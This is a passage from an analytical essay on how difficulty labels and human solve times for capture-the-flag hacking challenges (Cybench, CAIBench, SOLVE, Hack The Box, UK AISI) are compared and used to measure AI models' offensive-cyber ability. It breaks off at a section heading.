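There is less evidence for the top level. Zhang and colleagues list "professional" as the target audience of all four contests they used: Hack The Box's Cyber Apocalypse 2024 (17 tasks), SekaiCTF (12), GlacierCTF (9) and Hong Kong's HKCERT CTF (2). They scored contests before choosing them, but on practical qualities such as how many challenges still worked and how good the published solutions were.

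They do make two direct comparisons of difficulty. InterCode-CTF reports that its authors took an average of 3.5 minutes per task, while the first team to solve Cybench's hardest task took almost 25 hours. This is good evidence that Cybench's hardest tasks are much harder than InterCode-CTF's, but it is no evidence about how the easiest tasks compare. The first team to solve Cybench's easiest task took only two minutes.

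The other comparison matches a single pair of tasks. Zhang and colleagues judge that Cell, which has the highest difficulty marking in the NYU dataset, is comparable to RPGO, a Cybench task that took the first team 45 minutes to solve. They mention this to show how far Cybench extends beyond the NYU tasks, but it also means that one university-level task is probably harder than quite a few professional-level ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven Cybench tasks (17.5%) without help, and none of them had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes.

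The three collections therefore overlap. Cybench is probably the hardest on average and certainly includes some very hard tasks, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether typical professional-level tasks are too hard for university students, or typical university-level tasks too hard for high school students.

### Five stars for five kinds of people

Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, take the opposite approach and rate challenges one by one. CAIBench is a benchmark made of other benchmarks. It includes 38 of Cybench's 40 tasks, along with vulnerable machines, attack-defence services, robots and thousands of multiple-choice questions. The stars have these meanings:

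| Stars | Difficulty | Intended solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very Easy | Beginners, or high school students just starting in cybersecurity |
| 2 | Easy | Novices who know the basic concepts |
| 3 | Medium | University students, undergraduate or graduate |
| 4 | Hard | Working professionals, such as penetration testers |
| 5 | Very Hard | Elite competitors and advanced security researchers |

This is the most explicit published table for converting between difficulty labels and audience labels for CTF challenges. Readers who trust it can translate "medium" into "university-level", or the reverse.

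Sanz-Gómez and colleagues present the table as a way to match challenges to skill levels, but their experiments are on AI models, and they offer no results from people at those levels. The best model solved 75% of a basic set of 23 challenges and 46% of the Cybench tasks, so the Cybench tasks as a group were harder for AI models. This doesn't show that university students can solve three-star tasks or that they struggle with four-star ones. The researchers acknowledge that it would take long-term studies comparing AI systems with human professionals to find out whether benchmark scores correspond to professional competence.

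The same star rating can also cover very different kinds of work. Unbreakable, a Cybench task that requires "basic Python exploitation", has two stars. So does ColddBox, a VulnHub machine where the player must explore a WordPress site, guess a password, gain remote access and then take full control. Both might suit a novice, but ColddBox has several places to get stuck.

The one-star rating of Pingpong, an attack-defence service, is harder to interpret. The player attacks Pingpong by inserting a command into its input and then gains full control of the machine. In CAIBench's matches, a second AI agent on each team tries to repair the flaws, so the rating can describe only the original flaw, before any repair.

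Some tasks with similar flaws have ratings that look inconsistent. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues rate a robotics task at least medium when it asks the solver to log in to an industrial vehicle with its default password. Another robotics task, about weak or well-known passwords, has one star. The difference may be justified, for example by the effort needed to find the right machine on the network. But the table defines each level by its intended solvers, so an outsider can't use it to check the ratings against features of the tasks, such as the type of password flaw.

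### Seven tasks with two labels

Seven of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues call professional-level have one star in CAIBench, which puts them at the level of beginners or high school students. The seven are Delulu, Dynastic, It Has Begun, LootStash, Packed Away, Primary Knowledge and Urgent.

It Has Begun shows how little some of them require. The player receives a short script, a list of commands for a computer to run. One line contains the characters "tS_u0y_ll1w{BTH", which is the first half of the flag written backwards. Another line contains the second half in base64, a common way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A single standard command decodes it. The main risk is overlooking one half, and in some runs GPT-4o submitted the second half as if it were the whole flag. A student who had solved picoCTF's Mod 26 would have a reasonable chance at this task, though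 they might need to look up base64.

All seven tasks come from Cyber Apocalypse 2024, which its organiser, Hack The Box, described as open to everyone rather than as a contest for professionals. The event page, *Cyber Apocalypse 2024*, lists the difficulty as "Beginner to Advanced". The day before the contest began, the company streamed talks, including one on solving "Very Easy" challenges quickly and another on beginner forensics (recovering evidence from files and network traffic).

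The results also suggest a mixed field. According to *Cyber Apocalypse 2024 event recap* (panawesome, 2024), 5,730 teams submitted 42,848 flags, an average of about seven and a half per team out of a possible 67. Eight teams solved everything, and the winners, Friendly Maltese Citizens, did so in only a day. The recap describes very easy challenges for beginners and "insane" ones for professionals, so the organiser also used audience labels, but for single challenges.

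Hack The Box gave each challenge a difficulty label. A player's account, *Hackthebox CyberApocalypse 2024 CTF Writeup*, lists the web challenge Flag Command as "Very Easy - 300 points". Urgent, in which the player examines a suspicious email, was also Very Easy. The other six one-star tasks very probably had the same label, because Very Easy is Hack The Box's lowest level for challenges and one star is the lowest in CAIBench.

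The table adds MOTP, the login page with one-time passwords described at the beginning. It comes from HKCERT CTF and is one of the two Cybench tasks that CAIBench leaves out.

| Task | Organiser's label | Cybench description | CAIBench rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delulu | Very Easy (inferred) | Professional-level | 1 star |
| Dynastic | Very Easy (inferred) | Professional-level | 1 star |
| It Has Begun | Very Easy (inferred) | Professional-level | 1 star |
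| LootStash | Very Easy (inferred) | Professional-level | 1 star |
| Packed Away | Very Easy (inferred) | Professional-level | 1 star |
| Primary Knowledge | Very Easy (inferred) | Professional-level | 1 star |
| Urgent | Very Easy | Professional-level | 1 star |
| MOTP | Easy | Professional-level | Not included |

The organiser's labels and the stars may not be independent, because Hack The Box also uses stars. Its *hacktheboo-2024*, a collection of official solutions to another of its contests, gives one star to a task that asks players to add two numbers. If Sanz-Gómez and colleagues copied their stars from the organiser, the agreement between the two columns shows only that they copied correctly.

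### How the wrong label reached the tasks

Cybench's description mistakenly applies the level of an event to every task in it. Zhang and colleagues credit the AI Security Institute and OpenAI with distinguishing between high school, university and professional *competitions*, but then use the same words for tasks. This reasoning would make the welcome challenge in the 2019 DEF CON qualifier an elite challenge. An organiser who wants to attract professionals may still include easy challenges, so that newcomers have something to solve and strong teams have something to start with.

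The event's "professional" label was also doubtful. The contest was advertised to everyone from beginners up, and was professional only in that professionals took part and probably won.

The error affects seven of the 17 tasks (41%) that Cybench took from Hack The Box. Another eight Cybench tasks have two stars in CAIBench, the level for novices. If the stars are right, 15 of the 38 shared tasks (39%) are below university level. An AI system could then solve 15 "professional-level" tasks without solving one that would challenge a university student.

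Zhang and colleagues say that their tasks cover many levels of difficulty, and they publish the first solve time for every task, so a careful reader can see that some are easy. The label is misleading mainly when people quote a score without the times. "Solved 17.5% of professional-level tasks" describes the same result as "solved seven tasks that took the fastest human teams 11 minutes or less", but it sounds much more impressive.

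None of this shows that CAIBench is right about high school students. Hack The Box rates the seven tasks "Very Easy", the lowest level on its own scale, and Sanz-Gómez and colleagues added the claim about who can solve them. That claim is plausible for It Has Begun but less certain for Primary Knowledge, which involves RSA encryption. In picoCTF's first contest, the RSA challenge had far fewer solves than the Java challenge at the same level. That RSA challenge may have been harder than Primary Knowledge, but a student who has never encountered RSA may make little progress on either.

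### The opposite error

Labeling a task by its event's audience can also make it look easier than it is. If every picoCTF task counts as high school-level, so do the fourth-level problems from 2013, even though only three teams completed that level. Sorting by event would place those problems two difficulty levels below It Has Begun.

InterCode-CTF may have largely avoided this error by chance, because of the tasks it includes. Their average time of 3.5 minutes suggests that most are easy, but a few could still be hard. A set of 100 tasks would have the same average if 97 took two minutes each and three took 52 minutes each.

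CAIBench doesn't help much here, because neither of the two tasks it identifies as coming from picoCTF looks like one of picoCTF's hardest. They have one star and two stars, which is consistent with a high school label. In the one-star task, the solver has to find a flag by reading code, and all five AI models that Sanz-Gómez and colleagues timed on it finished in under a minute.

A proper test would give the same people some of the hardest picoCTF problems and the seven Hack The Box tasks. The picoCTF problems would probably be harder, because their organisers wrote them to challenge the strongest teams, while Hack The Box meant its Very Easy challenges for beginners. But without shared solvers, we can only infer this from what the organisers intended, and that kind of evidence misled people about Cybench.

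### What the tables can still do

The best defence of both schemes is that people can use their labels to rank tasks by difficulty and ignore what the labels imply about who can solve them.

CAIBench's stars probably order the Cybench tasks fairly well, at least at the extremes. The task It Has Begun has one star, while Robust CBC, which took the first human team almost 25 hours and requires several insights about cryptography, is rated at least hard. Someone could find where an AI system begins to fail by starting with the one-star tasks and working upwards, which depends only on the order of the levels and not on their names.

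Cybench's classification can similarly be defended as an ordering of collections by their hardest tasks. In 2024, Cybench was a good next choice for a researcher whose model had solved nearly everything in InterCode-CTF, even though it also contained easy tasks.

The defence fails when someone compares positions in two different collections. A one-star cryptography task and a one-star attack-defence service are each near the bottom of their own lists, but they may not be equally hard. As with easy, medium and hard labels, the order within each list doesn't show how the two lists compare. That requires some further link between them, and words such as "high school" and "professional" seem to provide one, although nobody has measured it.

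### Scoring the obstacles

Another approach describes what makes a challenge hard, regardless of its audience. VulnHub and Hack The Box do this informally when they tie a machine's level to the techniques it requires. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, has turned the idea into a formula called SOLVE ("Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities & Exploits"). It published version 0.5 in 2025, after using SOLVE internally.

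Somebody who knows the solution answers a set of questions about the challenge. The answers produce a score from 0 to 10 for each of four components:

- how hard the code is to read and understand, including how much of it there is;
- how hard the flaws are to find, which depends on how complicated they are and how widely they are spread through the code;
- how hard it is to turn the flaws into a working attack;
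- how much specialist knowledge the solver needs, for example in cryptography.

SOLVE combines the component scores with a formula that produces a result close to the highest one, rather than averaging them. A challenge with scores of 2, 2, 8 and 1 averages 3.25, which would make it easy, but its SOLVE score would be near 8, which is hard. This makes sense because a player who can't get past one step won't get the flag, however easy the others are. The drawback is that a challenge with one moderately hard component may score about the same as a challenge with four, even though the second gives a player more chances to fail.

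The SOLVE score has an advantage over audience labels because it can change with the conditions. Irregular points out that the same flaw is harder to exploit if the solver has no source code or the program was compiled with extra protections, and easier if the solver gets a hint. If an evaluator removed a hint from a university contest's challenge, its SOLVE score could rise while its label stayed "university-level".

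Irregular tested SOLVE on the 16 DownUnderCTF challenges mentioned earlier, from a contest in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. In straight-line fits, SOLVE scores accounted for about 79% of the variation in the challenge authors' own labels, 83% in the number of teams that solved each challenge and 72% in the first solve time, with the last two on logarithmic scales. The two solve statistics accounted for 88% of the variation in each other, and Irregular doesn't expect any predictor to beat that.

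This is a much better test than either audience scheme has had, and the results are encouraging. But it covers only 16 challenges, which Irregular chose. The organisers publish the authors' labels and solve statistics, so the scorers could have been influenced by knowing how the challenges had turned out. Nobody solved one of the challenges, so Irregular assigned it a first solve time of 48 hours, the length of the contest. There were also clear outliers, including "pyny" and "0day blog".

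The larger problem is that all 16 challenges came from one contest, DownUnderCTF. Irregular wants a score that people can compare across sources, because one contest's "easy" may be another's "medium". DownUnderCTF's own labels already put its challenges in a reasonable order, and Irregular describes SOLVE as comparable to those labels. Showing that SOLVE works between contests would require scoring challenges from at least two contests and checking the scores against the experience of people who had tried both sets.

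Irregular's judges also have to decide how complicated a flaw is, which in practice means comparing it with other flaws they know. Irregular accepts that different experts may give the same challenge different scores. It also says that SOLVE takes no account of the solver's abilities, but this can't be entirely true of the component for specialist knowledge. That component measures knowledge beyond what "any challenge-solver" would have, so the judge needs some idea of an ordinary solver. People return openly when Irregular explains the final scores:

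| SOLVE score | Label | Who should be able to solve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–3.9 | Easy | A newcomer to security research |
| 4.0–6.9 | Medium | An experienced security researcher |
| 7.0–8.9 | Hard | An expert security researcher |
| 9.0–10.0 | Expert | Someone with top security research skills |

The DownUnderCTF results support the order of the scores. They don't test these descriptions, because Irregular compared the scores with team results, not with team members' experience. The names are also easy to misread, since an expert should be able to solve a "hard" challenge and an "expert" challenge is meant for someone more skilled than that.

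A second scheme rates flaws in real computer systems. The appendix to *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) gives each flaw separate scores for how hard it is to detect, attack and repair. A flaw that an automatic scanner can find scores 2 for detection. An attack that uses public tools or published code scores 4, and custom attacks or chains of several flaws score higher.

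Descriptions like these allow some conversions without shared players. An attack that needs only published code, run without changes, is a 4 on this scale, Very Easy on VulnHub and Easy on Hack The Box. Someone can check this match by looking at the attack. But the match covers only that obstacle, and the three labels may not match for a challenge that is hard because players must understand an unusual program or notice an odd detail.

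*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a test of how well AI systems find bugs, bases its five difficulty tiers on the performance of a fixed panel of three AI models rather than on descriptions of people. The easiest tier contains the 33 challenges in which all three models crashed the program. The documentation defines difficulty as relative to this panel, not as a property of the flaw. This makes the labels easy to check and hard to misread, but they can't be converted into "university" or "professional" without testing people on the same challenges.

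SOLVE could in principle help settle the disagreement over the seven Hack The Box tasks, but version 0.5 excludes forensics, which rules out Urgent and It Has Begun. LootStash and Packed Away are reverse engineering tasks, in which the player works out what a program does, often with no flaw to find. Irregular scored such tasks at DownUnderCTF by setting the component for finding flaws to zero, and says that this sometimes gave unexpected results. That leaves Delulu, Dynastic and Primary Knowledge. If all three scored below 4, they would be suitable for "a newcomer in the field of security research", who might be a high school student or a graduate in a first job.

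## Can human solve times serve as a common unit?

Solve times look like a natural way to convert difficulty labels between contests such as picoCTF and DEF CON, because a minute is the same length in both. If one contest's "medium" challenges and another's "easy" challenges both take people about an hour, the two labels seem to mean the same thing. Minutes are also equally spaced, unlike labels such as "easy" and "medium".

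Human solve times are also easy to explain. Peters (2025) points out in *Extending cyber task horizons* that a policymaker can understand what it means for an AI model to succeed half the time at a hacking task that takes a human six minutes.

METR, a research non-profit, popularised this kind of measurement. It describes an AI system by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied the method to hacking and gives the formula behind it, which comes from exam design:

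chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *β*)))

Here *θ* is the solver's ability, *β* is the task's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get harder. A solver whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance. Exam designers estimate *β* from test-takers' answers. METR's method instead uses the logarithm of the time a human needs, so any error in that time becomes an error in the difficulty.

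### Four contests, four stopwatches

Cybench has the best-known set of human times for CTF challenges. Zhang and colleagues give each of its 40 tasks a first solve time, from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, and call these times an objective measure of difficulty. They also warn that the times depend on who competed and on the method of calculation, which differed between contests.

Hack The Box's scoreboard for Cyber Apocalypse 2024 showed when a given team solved each challenge, but not which team solved it first. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked up the eight teams that solved every challenge. For each challenge, they took the earliest of the eight times and subtracted the start time of the contest.

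This can overstate the true first solve time, because a team outside those eight may have been faster. Suppose a team of cryptography specialists solves a cipher nine minutes into the contest but never finishes the web challenges. The best of the eight teams starts the cipher after two hours and needs 15 minutes. Cybench would record 2 hours and 15 minutes, fifteen times the true figure. The method also assumes every challenge was available from the start. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of later releases, but the recorded time for any challenge released later would include hours when nobody could attempt it.

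SekaiCTF released its challenges in waves and announced each first solve automatically on Discord. Zhang and colleagues measured the time from each challenge's release to the announcement of its first solve. For GlacierCTF, which made similar announcements but released everything at once, they measured from the start of the contest. These times are better than the Hack The Box ones because they cover every team, but they still include any time the first solvers spent on other challenges beforehand.

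The times for HKCERT CTF's two tasks are rough guesses. Thirty-two minutes into the contest, organisers announced that ten teams had solved Back to the Past. Its recorded time is therefore 32 minutes, although the fastest team presumably finished earlier. Organisers announced the first solvers of MOTP, the login page with one-time passwords, 4 hours and 52 minutes after the start. They had released a second wave of challenges at the four-hour mark without saying which ones it included. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that an "easy" challenge wouldn't have gone unsolved for almost five hours, so they assumed MOTP was in the second wave and recorded 52 minutes.

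That is a sensible guess, but if MOTP was available from the start, its time should be 292 minutes, more than five times as long. The guess also relies on the difficulty label, so using MOTP to measure how long "easy" challenges take would be circular.

Errors of this size matter less across the whole of Cybench than for a single task. The longest first solve time is 747 times the shortest, or about nine and a half doublings, while a threefold error is about one and a half. The times also predicted fairly well what AI systems could do in 2024. At least one model solved 73% of the tasks with times of up to 11 minutes, and none solved a longer one without help. First solve times can therefore distinguish a ten-minute task from a ten-hour one, even if they come from different contests, but can't reliably distinguish a 30-minute task from a 50-minute one.

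### More teams, faster winners

A first solve time also depends on the number of teams competing. Zhang and colleagues list 4,493 teams for Cyber Apocalypse and 831 for GlacierCTF. Suppose both contests use the same challenge and each team has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving it within ten minutes. The chance that at least one team does so is 1 − 0.999^4,493, or 99%, in the larger contest and 1 − 0.999^831, or 56%, in the smaller one.

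Suppose the typical team needs four hours to solve a challenge, and about two-thirds of teams need between an hour and a half and eleven hours. If the times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and every team starts at once, the fastest of 4,493 teams will typically take about six and a half minutes, and the fastest of 831 will take a little over ten. Judged by the fastest time, the same challenge therefore looks more than 50% harder in the smaller contest.

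A stronger field could easily reverse this. If every team in the smaller contest worked twice as fast, its first solve would come after about five minutes. Cybench's Hack The Box times also come from only eight teams rather than the whole field. This tends to make the first solve time longer, while a large field tends to make it shorter, and nobody knows which effect is bigger for a given task.

The example also shows that no fixed multiplier can turn first solve times into typical times. The typical team needs 37 times as long as the winner of the larger contest. If teams differed more in speed, with two-thirds of them taking between 54 minutes and 18 hours, the typical team would need more than 200 times as long.

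Even the winning team's working time is uncertain. Three players who work together for 20 minutes do an hour of work in total, and a player who solves two challenges in a row may appear to have spent the whole time on the second.

### A six-minute horizon

A 2025 study by Peters put picoCTF, CSAW and Cybench tasks on a single scale of minutes, but only the Cybench times came from competition records. Peters, a software engineer, had hoped to collect submission times from old contests' websites, but most of the sites were gone or no longer worked. Peters instead estimated the picoCTF and CSAW times with help from an AI model, using Cybench tasks as reference points.

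The best models had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, a tenth of what METR had found for software tasks. One reader objected that first solve times reflect the fastest of a group rather than the time an expert would typically need. Peters agreed and said this could explain much of the gap, because the other CTF estimates were anchored to the same times. If a Cybench time was too short for an ordinary expert, it would have lowered the estimates for picoCTF and CSAW tasks too.

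A later study suggests how much the choice of human times can matter. Peters's work led to the formation of Lyptus Research, a non-profit that repeated the exercise with ten professional security practitioners, according to Peters's *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the best models now had a 50% horizon of roughly three hours, and that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

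Peters published the six-minute figure in July 2025, and Clark (2026) covered the new study in *Import AI 452* the following April. At one doubling every 5.7 months, nine months of progress would turn six minutes into about 18 minutes, and reaching three hours would take about 28 months. Unless progress sped up sharply, most of the difference between the two results therefore probably comes from changes in the measurement. The human times changed, but so did the models' budget, from at most 25 tool calls per CTF task in Peters's study to two million tokens in the newer one, and nobody has separated the two effects.

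### Hack The Box's own stopwatch

Hack The Box times its players differently from Cybench. The clock starts when a participant first downloads a challenge's files or starts its server, and stops when the participant submits the flag. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025), a Palisade Research study, reports that Hack The Box uses the median of these times to estimate difficulty. This method excludes the hours before anyone looked at the challenge, and the median doesn't depend on one exceptionally fast team.

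An invented example shows how much the choice of clock matters. Organisers release a challenge at noon, and five teams attempt it.

| Team | Opens the challenge | Submits the flag | Time from opening | Solves every challenge in the contest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12:00 | 12:40 | 40 minutes | No |
| B | 15:00 | 15:20 | 20 minutes | No |
| C | 12:30 | 14:30 | 2 hours | Yes |
| D | 13:00 | 9:00 the next day | 20 hours | No |
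| E | 12:00 | Never | None | No |

The first solve time, counted from the release, is 40 minutes. Cybench's method for Hack The Box would count only team C and give 2 hours and 30 minutes. The median time from opening to flag is 80 minutes, halfway between A's time and C's. The shortest time any team spent working on the challenge is B's 20 minutes. All four figures are correct, although they range from 20 minutes to 2 hours and 30 minutes.

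The median has its own flaws. Team D probably slept for part of its 20 hours, and a player who downloads every file at the start of a contest starts the clock on every challenge at once. The median also leaves out Team E, and such omissions cause more trouble as challenges get harder. If 1,000 players solve an easy challenge in a median of 60 minutes, and only the 30 best players solve a hard one, in a median of 90, the hard one seems to take only 50% longer, even though most of the 1,000 might never have solved it.

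In some groups, hardly anyone finishes. RAND, a research organisation, gave people eight hours and an AI chatbot for CTF challenges. According to its *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, the harder challenges were still very difficult for both novices and technical users, including some with a security background. We would learn little about groups like these from the average time of the people who finished.

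### One agent, two contests in a month

Petrov and Volkov used Hack The Box's times to study AI agents in two contests in March 2025. They ran the first, AI vs. Humans, with Hack The Box from 14 to 16 March. It had 20 challenges, 48 hours of play and $7,500 in prizes for the AI teams. Of the 403 teams that registered, 158 solved at least one challenge. The second was an AI track at Cyber Apocalypse, which ran from 21 to 26 March and had 62 challenges. There, 8,129 teams with 18,369 players registered, and 3,994 teams solved at least one challenge.

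| AI agent | Solved in AI vs. Humans (of 20) | Rank | Solved in Cyber Apocalypse (of 62) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 | 20 | 859 |
| Palisade Claude Code | 19 | 21 | 5 | 2,496 |
| FCT | 19 | 30 | – | – |
| imperturbable | 19 | 33 | – | – |
| Cyagent | 18 | 34 | – | – |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | 65 | – | – |
| Palisade React&Plan | 14 | 66 | 2 | 3,199 |
| Palisade Aider | – | – | 3 | 2,953 |

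CAI, an agent from the group that later published CAIBench, solved 95% of the challenges in one contest and 32% in the other, a week apart. The organizers had chosen the challenges in very different ways. To make it easy for AI teams to take part in AI vs. Humans, Petrov and Volkov used only cryptography and reverse engineering challenges that an agent could solve on its own computer. They also set the difficulty so that their React&Plan agent would solve about half, judging by its results on older challenges, but it solved 70%.

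Nobody adapted Cyber Apocalypse to AI agents in this way. It was Hack The Box's usual annual contest, covering a wide range of subjects, and about two-thirds of the challenges required interacting with another machine. Petrov and Volkov say Palisade's own agents did poorly because they weren't designed for that, but they don't explain CAI's results. CAI solved 20 of the 62 challenges, close to the roughly 21 that didn't need another machine, but these may not have been the same challenges.

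CAI's ranks in the two contests differ much less than its solve rates. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, it finished in the top 13% of one contest and the top 22% of the other. Human teams also found it harder to solve most of the challenges in Cyber Apocalypse, so ranks, unlike solve rates, partly correct for the choice of challenges.

Petrov and Volkov calculated a time horizon only for Cyber Apocalypse, since the agents had solved nearly everything in the other contest. They found that AI could complete half of the challenges that took a human about an hour. It is unclear which humans they mean, because the abstract refers to "a median human CTF participant", but the chart behind the estimate is labelled as using the top 1% of human teams. The top 1% would be 40 teams if they counted only teams that solved at least one challenge, or 81 if they counted every registered team.

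They also repeated the calculation with experts defined as larger or smaller shares of the leaderboard, and the estimates kept "a similar order of magnitude". That is enough agreement to judge whether the horizon is closer to an hour or a week, but it could hide a difference between 30 minutes and two hours, which might matter when converting between "easy" and "medium".

### The same challenge for beginners and experts

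*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) gives solve times by skill level from a survey of 29 people who had tried the previous year's Austria Cybersecurity Challenge. They rated their own hacking skills and reported how long they had spent on five of the contest's challenges. All were recruited on the contest's Discord server.

| Challenge | Organisers' label | People who tried it | Beginners (mean hours) | Intermediate | Advanced | Experts |
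|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed | Beginner | 18 | 3.0 | 1.69 | 1.0 | 0.62 |
| Cyber-Gateway | Easy | 7 | – | 0.95 | – | 0.1 |
| Nokia | Easy | 10 | 5.12 | 1.67 | – | 1.0 |
| KDF_Dream | Medium | 4 | – | 4.0 | – | 1.0 |
| 60-seconds-to-flag | Hard | 4 | – | 7.67 | – | – |

The average solve time for CorpoFeed falls with each step up in skill, from three hours for beginners to 37 minutes for experts. "Three-hour challenge" and "40-minute challenge" could therefore both be accurate descriptions of it.

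However, these averages come from very few players. Only two beginners gave a time for Nokia. The mean and standard deviation imply that one took about 15 minutes and the other about ten hours, so the average of 5.12 hours is far from both times. The table's entry for advanced players on CorpoFeed is a single player's time.

Some of the times aren't solve times, because Schachner and Wachter asked how long people had *spent* on a challenge, and the averages include people who didn't solve it. All four people who tried KDF_Dream gave a time, but only one solved it. The published survey responses indicate that the solver was an intermediate player and that the expert failed. The expert seems to have stopped after an hour, whereas the intermediate player kept going. Treating the expert's hour as a solve time would make the challenge look four times as easy for experts as for intermediate players.

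The survey also provides no constant factor for converting one group's times into another's. Intermediate players took 1.7 times as long as the expert on Nokia, 2.7 times as long as experts on CorpoFeed and 9.5 times as long on Cyber-Gateway. With so few people, chance alone could make the ratios vary this much. But there is also good reason to expect the ratio to vary between challenges, because experience saves far more time on a familiar technique than on a puzzle that is new to everyone.

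### Paying experts to do the tasks

Evaluators can avoid many of these problems by hiring people and timing them. The clock starts when the person starts, nobody is racing for a prize, and the results include failed attempts. But hiring people is expensive, so the samples are small and many of the times are estimates.

UK AISI gives every task in its set of short hacking tests an expert completion time, either measured or estimated. It then uses each AI model's success rate on tasks of different lengths to calculate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

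The gap between that and the one-hour horizon from Cyber Apocalypse may come from the different success rates, since Petrov and Volkov used 50%. Suppose a model's odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. If it succeeds 80% of the time on 16-minute tasks, its odds are 4 to 1 at that length, 2 to 1 at 32 minutes and even at 64 minutes, so its 50% horizon is about an hour. Actual models' odds may fall faster or more slowly, but horizons with different success rates aren't comparable without this kind of adjustment.

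UK AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. It says the limit understates what recent models can do. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that UK AISI can't calculate a horizon for them.

In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. A 16-minute horizon would reach 64 minutes in 16 months at the first rate and in just over nine months at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. UK AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or a one-off jump.

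The estimate doesn't depend heavily on any single model. Leaving out any one model from before Mythos Preview gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate is also close to the 4.2 months that UK AISI derives from METR's results on software tasks.

UK AISI is more worried about the human times. It has timed few people on its six longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours. Other experts might have been faster or slower, and the estimated times may be too high or too low.

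Some of these errors would leave the doubling time unchanged. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the growth rate would be the same. Errors that affect only the longer tasks are more serious because they change that rate. Suppose horizons seem to rise from 16 minutes to 64 over 9.4 months, but the "64-minute" tasks really take an expert 45 minutes. The doubling time is then about 6.3 months instead of 4.7. The long tasks have the fewest human times, and they matter most for the newest models.

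A human solve time measures only how long a task takes a person. UK AISI adds that AI systems struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard.

### Which times can be compared?

| Kind of time | Whose time it is | When the clock starts | Reasonable comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| First solve time (SekaiCTF, GlacierCTF) | The fastest team in the field | Release of the challenge | Challenges in the same contest; very large differences between contests |
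| Cybench's times for Hack The Box | The fastest of eight very strong teams | Start of the contest | Other challenges in that contest |
| Hack The Box's median | The middle participant among those who submitted the flag | First access to the challenge | Hack The Box challenges solved by similar players |
| Self-reported time | Whoever answers the survey | Whenever the respondent remembers starting | Answers from the same people, with failures kept separate |
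| Commissioned expert's time | A few hired professionals | Start of work | Tasks timed with similar experts, tools and instructions |

People often compare times across these rows, even when the times measure different things. In 2024, the best models solved Cybench tasks with first solve times of up to 11 minutes. In 2025, Petrov and Volkov gave a horizon of about an hour. Both sets of challenges came at least partly from Cyber Apocalypse. AI systems did improve between the two studies, but the five- or sixfold difference between these figures doesn't measure by how much. The 11 minutes was the fastest human team's time on the longest task that any model solved, while the hour was the median time for tasks that AI solved half the time.

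Zhang and colleagues' comparison with InterCode-CTF also mixes two kinds of time. The InterCode-CTF average of 3.5 minutes comes from its creators, while Cybench's times come from the first team to solve each task in a competition. A Cybench task with a first solve time of 3.5 minutes is probably harder than an average InterCode-CTF task, so correcting the mismatch would widen the gap.

Solve times can be used to convert between difficulty labels when the same people are timed in the same way. For example, Hack The Box could publish median solve times for its Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, using only players who had solved plenty of each. A newcomer could then see how much longer a Medium challenge usually takes than an Easy one. Extending this to picoCTF would require timing the same players there in the same way.

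Even then, the conversion would only cover time, which isn't always what people mean by difficulty. The DEF CON team that typed out photographs of paper strips spent many hours on work that any careful person could have done. A challenge that needs one unusual idea may take an expert five minutes, while a beginner may not solve it in a whole weekend.

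## Can competitors who play several events link the scales?

Schools have a similar problem when two classes sit different exams. A student who gets 60% on a hard paper may know more than one who gets 80% on an easy paper. But if some students sit both papers, an examiner can use their marks to measure how much harder one paper is than the other and put everyone on a single scale. Testing specialists call this linking. CTFs look well suited to it because many teams enter several contests a year and the scoreboards are public.

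### The Rasch model

The simplest formula for the job is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

chance of solving = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

This is the formula that Peters used for time horizons, with the slope, *a*, set to 1 so that every challenge separates strong teams from weak ones equally sharply. Ability is a number for the player or team, difficulty is a number for the challenge, and *e* is a constant, about 2.718. The chance of a solve depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. It is 50% when they are equal, 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% at two units above and 12% at two units below.

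Analysts start with a table of who solved what and use a computer to find the abilities and difficulties that make those results most likely. The results don't determine where zero is, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Analysts therefore choose a zero, such as the average ability of the competitors. A difficulty of 0 in one contest can't be compared with a difficulty of 0 in another until something links the two scales.

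Perfect scores also cause trouble, because someone who answers every question correctly could be slightly or vastly better than the hardest question requires. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, used the Rasch model to put 16,240 candidates and several versions of a test on a common scale. When estimating abilities, it had to leave out anyone who got everything right or everything wrong.

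Plain solve rates are most misleading when strong competitors face only hard tasks. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) describes a simulation with six kinds of cyberattack, with difficulties from −1.5 for a port scan to 2 for a nation-state attack. A weak security system faces the three easiest, and a strong one faces the four hardest. If the weak system's ability were 0 and the strong one's were 1, the Rasch formula would give them average scores of 69% and 53%, so the weak system would look better. On basic phishing, the only attack that both face, the strong system would score 79% and the weak one 57%.

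### A student contest and an elite one

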